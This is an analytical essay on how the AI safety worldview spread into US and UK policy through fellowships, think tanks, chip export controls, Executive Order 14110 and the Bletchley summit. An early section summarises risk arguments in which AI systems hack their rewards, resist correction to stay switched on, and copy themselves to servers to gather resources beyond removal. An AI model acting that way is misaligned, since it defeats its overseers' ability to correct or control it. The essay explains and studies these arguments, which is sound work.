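# How the AI safety worldview spreads through policy communities, and whether the reforms that follow are the ones intended

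## What does the AI safety worldview ask for, and what would count as success?

The AI safety worldview is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including the loss of human control over AI systems, and that developers and governments must act before it does. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that improves its own design until it far surpasses its makers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known modern version of the worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Organised advocacy soon followed, with a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that led to an open letter for safe and beneficial AI. More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by the time Belfield (2020) wrote *Activism by the AI Community*. Donors also paid to increase the number of people working on the problem. In 2023 the heads of the three main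 companies building advanced AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, recounts.

The term "AI safety" causes some confusion because it has both a broad and a narrow sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that many researchers would probably accept a definition covering every harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy, but in practice often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad definition is better. The political programme that spread after 2023 grew mostly out of the narrow usage, but a government office with "safety" in its title may be pursuing safety in either sense.

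### Four claims

The argument rests on four claims: very capable AI may come soon, it may not do what its makers intend, the resulting harm could be irreversible, and competition between developers will not prevent that harm. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argued for all four in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short paper that *Science* published in May 2024.

They asked readers to take seriously the possibility that general-purpose systems will outperform people across many critical domains within "the current decade or the next". As evidence, they cited that each year spending on training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If those rates simply multiply, effective training effort grows about tenfold a year.

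Such a system might misbehave because developers train models partly by rewarding them, and the reward usually fails to capture everything the developers want. The model may learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. Training data also never covers every situation the model will meet. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the older philosophical version of the argument, which goes further. According to this version, staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping its goal unchanged help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. A system that pursues these intermediate goals will resist correction once people notice that something is wrong, and will succeed if it has also improved itself to well beyond human ability. Bengio and colleagues rely much less on such self-improvement. For them,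 it is enough that AI systems get good at hacking, persuasion and planning.

The claim about irreversible harm comes in two versions. In the more dramatic one, an AI system copies itself to servers around the world, gathers money and allies, and cannot be removed. In the other, firms and armies hand over one decision after another because human checking is slow and expensive, until people can no longer take the decisions back. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely event can warrant as much worry as a likely one if it is bad enough, and much of the worldview rests on this point. The paper also acknowledges that opinions vary on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the odds at one in a thousand and someone who puts them at one in two may therefore back the same testing law, though they will soon disagree about how much to give up for safety.

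The dull route already includes the claim about competition. A firm that keeps expensive human checks falls behind one that drops them, so a single company's good intentions are not enough.

Much of the policy case requires accepting far less than this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper whose 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, bases its argument on three practical difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, developers struggle to stop people misusing a model after release, and models spread. Its clearest example of spread is LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on several websites. The paper lists evading human control among its examples of dangerous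 abilities, alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. But a legislator who considers loss of control a fantasy could accept nearly all of its proposals because of the biological weapons risk alone, so the potential coalition for the programme is a good deal wider than the group that believes the whole argument.

### Halt it, or stay ahead

Those who do believe it disagree sharply about what follows. One camp wants to halt AI development. Its most established organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines MIRI's 2025 text *The Problem* alongside the manifestos of two opposed groups. In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to "disempower and wipe out humanity", whether as an aim or a side effect, and that the companies are not treating the problem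 seriously. It wants an international response that can stop AI development or severely restrict it, with an "off switch" ready. *Taking control* proposes moving all frontier work (work on the most capable general-purpose models) into one secure international facility.

The other camp wants careful developers to remain in the lead. It argues that somebody will build these systems anyway, that researchers need access to the most capable models to study the dangers, and that a leading company can set practices that others follow. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, is the company most closely associated with this position.

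Both camps accept that the danger is real, but they disagree about how hard the problem is and what competition does. If misaligned goals are the default outcome and nobody knows how to prevent them, it hardly matters who develops advanced AI first, because everyone loses. But if patient engineering can solve the problem, who gets there first matters a great deal, and a careful company that stops alone only takes itself out of the race. It is also unsettled whether a careful competitor slows the race or speeds it up, and whether states could verify a halt. When researchers met in May 2023 to discuss what was blocking good safety practice, one obstacle they listed was the incentive to race, which they described in the same terms as the careful developer's central argument, "if we do not get there first, a less responsible actor will".

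Bengio and colleagues proposed requirements that people in either camp could accept. The requirements would tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows, with "extreme governance measures" held in reserve in case safety proves too difficult. This postpones the disagreement until someone has to decide whether a model has reached a milestone.

### A yardstick from 2023 and 2024

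People in the AI safety movement wrote down their goals early, so its success can be judged against those goals rather than ones chosen afterwards. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, ran between 26 April and 8 May 2023. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied, a response rate of 55.4 per cent. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what the companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

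On average, 85.2 per cent of the experts agreed with each statement, and 98 per cent backed risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by third parties. This is weak evidence that the measures would work. Schuett and colleagues say that their list of experts probably leaned towards people they knew, and that abstract wording probably raised agreement. It is easy to favour an audit when nobody has said who pays for it or what happens if the model fails. The survey is still about as good a record as one could hope for of what an influential group wanted in the spring of 2023, and the bias towards insiders matters less for that purpose.

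Support was nearly unanimous for measures that companies would carry out or commission themselves, but lower for those involving a government. 78 per cent wanted companies to register large training runs with a government, and 73 per cent wanted them to notify one before releasing a powerful model. The researchers guessed that respondents were unsure which government body the registration statement meant, because it didn't specify one. Employees of AI companies, who made up 25 of the 51 respondents, supported the list as a whole more strongly on average than academics or civil society did. But their average score for pausing work when dangerous capabilities appear was 1.36, against 1.91 for each of the other two groups, and their average for notifying a government was 0.55, against 1.45 for academics. With groups this small, neither gap was statistically significant, though both are in the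 direction one would expect from people whose employers would have to pause work or notify a government.

Taken with the two policy papers, the survey gives a list of five aims.

| Aim | Schuett and colleagues, spring 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can see dangerous capabilities | 96% for reporting accidents and near misses; 78% for registering large training runs | Disclosure duties, monitoring, protection for whistleblowers | Registration of frontier systems, incident reports, monitoring of supercomputer use |
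| Outsiders check developers' claims | 98% for third-party audits | Expert outside scrutiny with enough access, time and money | On-site auditors with access to a model's inner workings from the start of development |
| Developers must stop when safeguards are lacking | 92% for pausing when sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | Risk assessments that decide whether a release goes ahead | Developers carry the burden of proving that risk is acceptable |
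| States can slow or halt development | No statement | Licences for release, perhaps also for development, in the highest-risk cases | Power to license, restrict and halt |
| Rivals are bound by agreement | No statement | Best practices that may grow into international standards | National bodies able to broker international agreements |

The cells are empty because the survey was about companies and had no statement on licensing or treaties. It therefore didn't measure how far the experts agreed on these two aims, which are the most demanding. Anderljung and colleagues were hesitant about licensing. They thought it could burden developers excessively if governments imposed it on the models of 2023, and they warned that hasty rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, strengthen the largest firms, or leave a regulator with so little expertise that the industry ends up steering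 it. A law without licensing is therefore a defeat by the standard of Bengio and colleagues, but may be a sensible delay by that of Anderljung and colleagues.

### How a policy travels

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's or organisation's adoption of a policy makes others more likely to adopt it. *Transnational diffusion*, a handbook chapter, reports that scholars agree interdependence distinguishes diffusion from coincidence. If two countries work out the same rule independently, that is convergence rather than diffusion.

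Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett's *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) sorts the explanations for why policies spread into four families. The one people usually have in mind is learning, as when a town builds a roundabout after seeing injuries fall at its neighbour's. In competition, a country cuts its company tax because the country next door has done so and investors might leave. In coercion, a government sells its railway because a lender made that a condition of a loan. The fourth family, whose mechanism the three scholars elsewhere call emulation, stresses how experts and international bodies define what a respectable country does. A school emulates when it brings in a uniform because admired schools have one, without asking what uniforms achieve.

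How a policy spreads affects what the adopting country ends up with. In the concluding chapter of a book on the spread of markets and democracy, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation, but doubted that governments learn in the way economics textbooks describe, because that requires too much information. They studied policies such as taxation and privatisation, so their findings may not apply to AI, though AI catastrophe looks, if anything, harder to learn about. A minister cannot count the disasters that a testing regime averted the way the town can count injuries at the roundabout, and can at best learn smaller things, such as whether auditors find faults that the company missed. That leaves a lot of room for emulation, in which a government can copy an institution's name and organisational chart without the powers that made it useful. Competition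 could make rules stricter or looser; a country may, for example, loosen its rules to attract AI companies.

Officials facing a technical question tend to ask specialists. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who, under uncertainty, explain a problem's causes to governments and propose policies for it. These experts share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy programme. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argued that scholars had applied the idea too narrowly, mostly to scientists and to one case at a time.

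Belfield summarises Cross's five conditions for these networks to prevail: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them; the field has respected quantitative data, and the experts' goals fit the habits of existing institutions; the experts arrive early, or while the matter is still technical; and they are credible and more united than their rivals. Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and so wrote partly about his own colleagues, checked these conditions against the record of AI researchers and campaigners from 2013 to 2019. His cases extended well beyond catastrophic risk and included autonomous weapons and staff protests at Google. He judged the conditions mostly favourable and predicted that the opportunity for influence would shrink as the subject became familiar and partisan.

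Holders of the AI safety worldview only partly fit the definition. They have prominence, access and famous scientists, but fewer respected numbers. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but there is no accepted way to measure the chance of losing control of AI. They may not be united either, since they disagree about halting development. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their abstract that there is "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. A government that consults this community may be firmly advised to test models but get conflicting advice on what to do when a model fails.

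### Four stages of success, and who gets the credit

Suppose a company publishes a policy promising to test whether each new model can help someone make a pathogen. The company has adopted the worldview's language, but so far it has only written a document. If a legislature then requires every large developer to have such a policy, it has adopted the rule. If the company responds by testing earlier and more rigorously and by giving outsiders access, its conduct has changed. If the company finds through testing that a model would have guided an amateur to a working weapon, and holds that model back, the risk has gone down.

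Progress can stall after any of these. In Schuett and colleagues' simple model of how AI rules come about, companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies take them up, and legislators write the standards into law. A law made this way may require only what the leading companies already do. It would still bind companies that lag behind and make it harder for the leaders to retreat, but the leaders would not have to change anything when it takes effect. In a worse case, which sociologists call decoupling, an organisation formally adopts a rule and carries on as before.

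More testing does not guarantee less danger. Bengio and colleagues note that tests can show a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a task in the laboratory may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. Anderljung and colleagues worry that shallow audits create false assurance, which could leave everyone worse off than no audit. A company that holds back a dangerous model may only delay the danger, though the delay can be valuable if somebody uses it to prepare defences. Anderljung and colleagues report that other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one to two years of its release.

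The stages can also occur out of order. A company may test more because its insurers or engineers insist, even when no law requires it, and the risk may fall for reasons unrelated to policy.

This leads to an attribution problem, since a policy's adoption after advocacy does not show that the advocacy caused it. Campaigners may have persuaded a legislator, or they may have picked one who already agreed. A dramatic product launch may have alarmed campaigners and legislators alike. Swoboda and colleagues raise this problem against critics who say that talk of extinction drives hype and investment in AI. They reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. One of them worked at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extinction risk. Their reply is fair, and it applies equally to the movement's own victories, since ChatGPT is also a simple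 explanation for why governments began to regulate AI in 2023.

Some cases allow more confidence that advocacy caused the change. Google's work on Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. The employees had made a specific demand, and Google, which had been doing the opposite, reversed course within weeks. Influence on most AI legislation is harder to trace, because several groups usually want some version of it and the drafting takes years. The better evidence there is a clause that appears first in the advocates' draft, that no company or ministry had asked for, and that reaches the final text with its wording intact.

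## How did people who hold this view gain influence inside government?

In the United States, people who hold the AI safety worldview gained influence mainly by becoming staff. Donors paid for research institutes and fellowships that placed people in congressional offices, federal agencies and the White House, where officials were short of technical advice. The funding and the job titles are on record, but it is much harder to show that any particular decision would have gone differently without these staff.

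### How the community recruits

Many early recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who believe future generations matter so much that preventing human extinction should be one of our top priorities.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied this community from the outside in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). Field-building is deliberate spending on careers, fellowships, forums and institutes to enlarge the community working on a problem. In an abstract on the website of Princeton CITP, the university centre where the team worked, they argue that the community's members have a lasting say in debates about AI because they are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

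Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team first looked at the Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to longtermist causes. They then examined the web forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions that community members use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes this approach as ethnography. Ahmed and colleagues call the community "epistemic" because its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Haas sets a stricter test, which also requires recognised expertise and a common policy programme.

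They describe four practices that hold the community together and spread its ideas. One is career advice, along with the forums where newcomers meet. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours runs a job board that sorts vacancies by the problem they might help solve. Ahmed noticed that its AI jobs, once at places like OpenAI and Anthropic, had come to include some at Microsoft and the British government. The site favours problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and Ahmed thinks AI safety now attracts too much money to count as neglected. 80,000 Hours' guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* recommends university groups as a way to bring many more students into the field, but warns that they easily fall apart without strong organisers.

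People in the AI safety community forecast when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster, a probability they call p(doom). These forecasts put numbers on a danger that nobody has yet observed. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed meetings on AI. At one of them he asked everyone in the room for their p(doom), as the journalist Justin Hendrix recounts in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). There is no accepted way to measure p(doom), but by asking for it Schumer had already adopted the community's way of framing the question.

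Research papers let people join the field without sharing the whole worldview. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the philosophers' worries into five engineering problems, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the task. A student can work on that without having an opinion about extinction. Money had a similar effect. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of teaching for a term and never asked what cause the money was for. She also objects that people post research on the forums without peer review and build on it very quickly.

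In the most striking of the prize competitions, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million in September 2022 for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI. The organisers said they strongly suspected that they were wrong somewhere. Their AI work might be a misguided sideshow, might deserve even more money, or might focus on the wrong parts of the problem. That is unusually open for a funder, although the fund wrote the questions and the contest took its estimates as the starting point. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November, and the fund collapsed with it before the deadline for entries.

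Ahmed and colleagues did not compare this community with any other, so their study cannot show how unusual these features are. Economists, for example, also have job boards, forecasts and prizes. The study's own peer review was also a little unusual, and resembled a milder version of what Ahmed dislikes about the forums. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that the issue's authors reviewed one another's papers as part of the process.

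### From donor to desk

When students who had read the forums took policy jobs in Washington, the money for their salaries often came from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, traced its grants and connections.

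| Recipient | What it is | Grants from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Technology policy centre at Georgetown University | $55 million before its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND | Large think tank with long-standing government ties | $5.5 million for AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, both in spring 2023 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Places and pays technology fellows | Nearly $3 million set aside in 2022 for the first fellows |
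| Center for AI Safety | Organiser of the 2023 statement on extinction risk | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
| OpenAI | AI company | $30 million in 2017 for safety work |

The same few people have held positions at several of these institutions. Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, then oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House, then became head of RAND, where he had discretion over how to spend both grants. In September 2023 he also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body connected with Anthropic's governance. RAND's spokesman told Politico that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its results, and CSET's spokeswoman said that it chooses its own research and recommendations. Both statements may well be true, since a donor has no need to tell an institution what to write if its director already shares the donor's concerns.

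Horizon is the most direct of these routes because it pays people who work inside government offices. In October 2023, its fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees that handle much technology law.

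The programme has grown a good deal since. Early in 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service counted more than 80 placements since 2022 and was training 35 more fellows, its largest cohort so far. *Where They're Serving* reports that TechCongress, an older scheme that works only in Congress, placed 15 technologists in 2026. For 2027 Horizon is offering salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 for one or two years, after ten weeks of part-time training. It lists the White House and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, among its past hosts.

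Fellows also tend to stay in policy. Founders Pledge's charity evaluation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found that every fellow who had finished the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service, but the evaluators thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. They relied solely on fellows' own accounts for evidence that the programme influenced their decision to enter public service, and people who apply for a policy fellowship presumably already wanted to work in policy.

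Horizon funds its fellows in full while they work for a host office. Senator Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the senator's aides always supervise his fellow. Horizon declined to tell Politico how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* uses tax filings to count $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. About two-fifths of that, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and the real share could be higher if any of their money went through an intermediary. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue with Burrell, told Hendrix that EA and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Horizon's recorded grants average about that much a year, but they also pay for fellows in agencies and think tanks.

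The arrangement is legal. Politico cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants stricter safeguards. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests or draft laws that could benefit its backers. Open Philanthropy's web page said fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from.

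Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and doesn't steer fellows to particular offices. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The effective altruism movement's own opportunities board advertises the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "AI safety & policy", so some applicants will probably believe in long-term AI risk even if Horizon doesn't screen for it.

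### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips or much of the machinery for making advanced chips. AI safety researchers care about chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and because chips are far easier to track than software or ideas.

The case for CSET's influence is fairly strong. In 2020 two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which urged the United States and its allies to control exports of chipmaking equipment. Khan later joined the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET fellow, also joined the council's staff and led its technology team. Matheny held his White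 House post until summer 2022. That June other CSET researchers reported in *Silicon Twist* that American companies had designed nearly all the AI chips they could identify in the Chinese military's purchase records. So people who had worked out which exports to restrict, and why, held relevant government posts when the government imposed the restrictions.

Washington was already moving toward tighter chip controls without them, though. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020 and pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. An administration that believed this would probably have tightened chip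 exports regardless of who was on its staff. CSET more likely influenced the timing and design of the controls. Its researchers knew which machines China could not replace, and they helped make the case for restricting a whole class of chips instead of blacklisting one buyer at a time. Without them, the controls might have come later and let more chips through.

Hardly anyone presented the rules as a way to avoid losing control of AI. Khan and Flynn wrote about democracies and China, and the Commerce Department justified the rules by citing China's military use of AI. The worldview's supporters got rules they wanted, but the government didn't adopt their reasons.

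The missing reasons mattered later, when the government loosened the controls. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, had soon produced a version for China that fell just within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023. Then on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip much more powerful than the earlier limits allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The department changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. The reversal was only partial, because the announcement left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Supporters of the sales said they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which is close to the title of Khan and Flynn's paper. That argument could win over someone who had backed the controls to beat China, but it would be much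 less reassuring to someone who thinks the race itself is the danger.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects including discrimination, workers' rights and visas for specialists, but its reporting requirements were the part closest to the AI safety programme. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers to tell the government when they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters.

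RAND staff had been pushing for something stronger. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, with a detailed plan to license advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the plan and its authorship off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said the plan wasn't final. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements. Politico's sources were a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting.

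The order's threshold also suggests a link to the network. In July 2023 a paper by Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example of where regulators might draw a line, and three months later the order used the same figure. The match is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show who brought the figure to the White House, since the paper's contributors included company staff with their own contacts there.

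Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without RAND. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and in July seven companies had already promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models and share information about risks. Most of the order's other provisions had their own advocates. But the companies' promises were voluntary, and it is hard to see who else would have insisted on a compulsory report with a numerical trigger. RAND's influence thus seems real but limited to a small part of a long order, which did not include the licensing Alstott had wanted.

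The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it. The threshold lasted longer because state legislators borrowed it for their own bills. The chip controls stayed in place for most of 2025, probably because both parties had their own reasons to keep them, whereas the reporting duty had few defenders outside the circle that had proposed it.

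### Unelected donors and diverted attention

Critics had objected to the network before Biden signed the order. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended one of Schumer's meetings, told Politico that the focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that the network's influence was "all kind of hidden". Both thought that rules on who may build advanced AI would protect the companies already building it. They also pointed to financial ties. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board.

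Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that its grantees held varied views and that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies while leaving smaller ones alone. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. The companies were also divided over licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". If the network had been a front for Anthropic, its best-known experts would probably not have campaigned for a policy that an Anthropic founder publicly rejected. Raji's point about licensing doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a rule proposed sincerely can still entrench the companies that can afford to comply.

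The complaint about unelected donors is harder to answer. Zwetsloot mainly argues that Congress lacks technical staff and that offices without them are vulnerable to corporate lobbyists. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) also starts from how far lawmakers have fallen behind the technology. Horizon does not take corporate or government money, according to a profile by fundsforNGOs, and Zwetsloot told Politico that he hopes such fellowships will one day be unnecessary. These points are enough to explain why senators accept the fellows, but not why a few donors should decide which kinds of expertise the Senate gets for free. The objection applies equally to other privately funded fellowships, and Venkatasubramanian made the same complaint about the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Congress could largely answer the objection by hiring its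 own specialists.

Venkatasubramanian argued that all this drew attention away from present harms, because Congress gives technology one brief period of attention and whatever fills it crowds out the rest. Ahmed made the same argument to Overthink about the executive order. In her view, its provisions on weapons and computing power had taken energy from more practical rules for AI in everyday life. She also doubted the danger, since instructions for biological weapons have long been online and an attacker still needs a laboratory.

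The best direct evidence on whether fear of AI catastrophe distracts from immediate harms concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and immediate harms remained their greater concern. The experiments didn't test whether policymakers can work on both at once, and a Senate committee with two technology staffers may not be able to.

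The government's later actions don't fit well with the claim that long-term risk crowded out other AI issues. Executive Order 14110 covered civil rights and workers as well as catastrophic risk. In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and by the end of that year it had passed no comparable law on catastrophic AI risk. If long-term risk did take up the attention, its advocates got very little from Congress as a result. A privacy or discrimination bill may still have gone further in the autumn of 2023 if staff had spent those months on it, but nobody seems to have measured how much staff time went to long-term risk.

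### What insularity costs

Raji contrasted the EA network with the loose alliance of civil rights groups on her own side: "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology." She meant this as a warning, but it also fits one of Cross's conditions for expert influence, that the experts be more united than their rivals. A Senate office's only technology adviser, with a week to comment on a draft, benefits greatly from colleagues who already agree on the terms and can send over a finished text.

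That kind of agreement is less useful with people who haven't read the same books. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that when researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, they left academia's problems behind but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. Peer review is slow and often petty, but a finding that has survived hostile referees is easier to defend before a sceptical committee than one that friends have praised on a forum. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* treats the resulting sameness of outlook as a risk and proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose their test results so that outsiders can challenge them.

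Secrecy about ties to effective altruism (EA) does further harm. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's connection to EA. There can be innocent reasons for this, since FTX's collapse had made the name embarrassing and many people in the field don't consider themselves effective altruists. But a senator who learns of the connection from a journalist may well start to doubt sound advice. The Trump administration later used the EA label as a line of attack.

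The community also lost possible allies. Third-party audits and protection for whistleblowers, both on the 2023 list of aims, would help someone investigating a biased hiring system as much as someone worried about rogue AI. Yet *Mind the Gap!* describes how researchers in AI safety and AI ethics still work largely separately, and in September 2023 the civil rights groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill. Some people inside the movement complain that its funders keep paying for policy research when existing proposals have no one to draft them as bills and campaign for them. The public following was still small when Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a San Francisco protest for a pause in AI development, where the crowd would have fitted into a couple of train carriages.

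## How did the view pass from one government to another, and what changed on the way?

In Britain the AI safety worldview reached the prime minister within a few months in 2023. That March, Rishi Sunak's government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. In April it set aside £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and use general-purpose models. In June Sunak gave the taskforce to Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just argued in the Financial Times for slowing down "the race to God-like AI". By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, with Bengio on its advisory board, and its main job was to test other developers' models for dangers.

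Sunak had also heard the argument from the companies. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Six days later the three company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Sunak had another motive, since Britain wanted an international role after leaving the EU and a summit on AI risk would provide one. Hogarth's appointment is the best evidence that the worldview itself mattered, because the taskforce's purpose changed once he was running it. But Sunak may have already changed his mind and chosen Hogarth for that reason.

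In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the same sentence about extinction to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note. In their critical review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, they found many bold claims with little support, so the warning she repeated was not settled science.

### Bletchley, and the bill that never came

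Sunak's government held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It made the gravest risks from frontier AI the main subject and invited China, which caused a row. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the United States, China, the EU, Britain and 25 other countries signed the resulting declaration, which recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration placed no obligations on companies. Britain and the United States also announced the first two safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. The British one grew out of Hogarth's taskforce.

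An institute suited a government that had promised light regulation. In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Testing would provide that understanding without imposing a duty on any company. Both people who feared extinction and people who wanted AI investment could support testing.

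Labour promised to go further, pledging in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Peter Kyle, soon to be technology secretary, had said that a statutory code would make companies share their test results. Labour won the election that July. A year later it had not even published a consultation, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, found no AI bill in the government's programme for the next session either.

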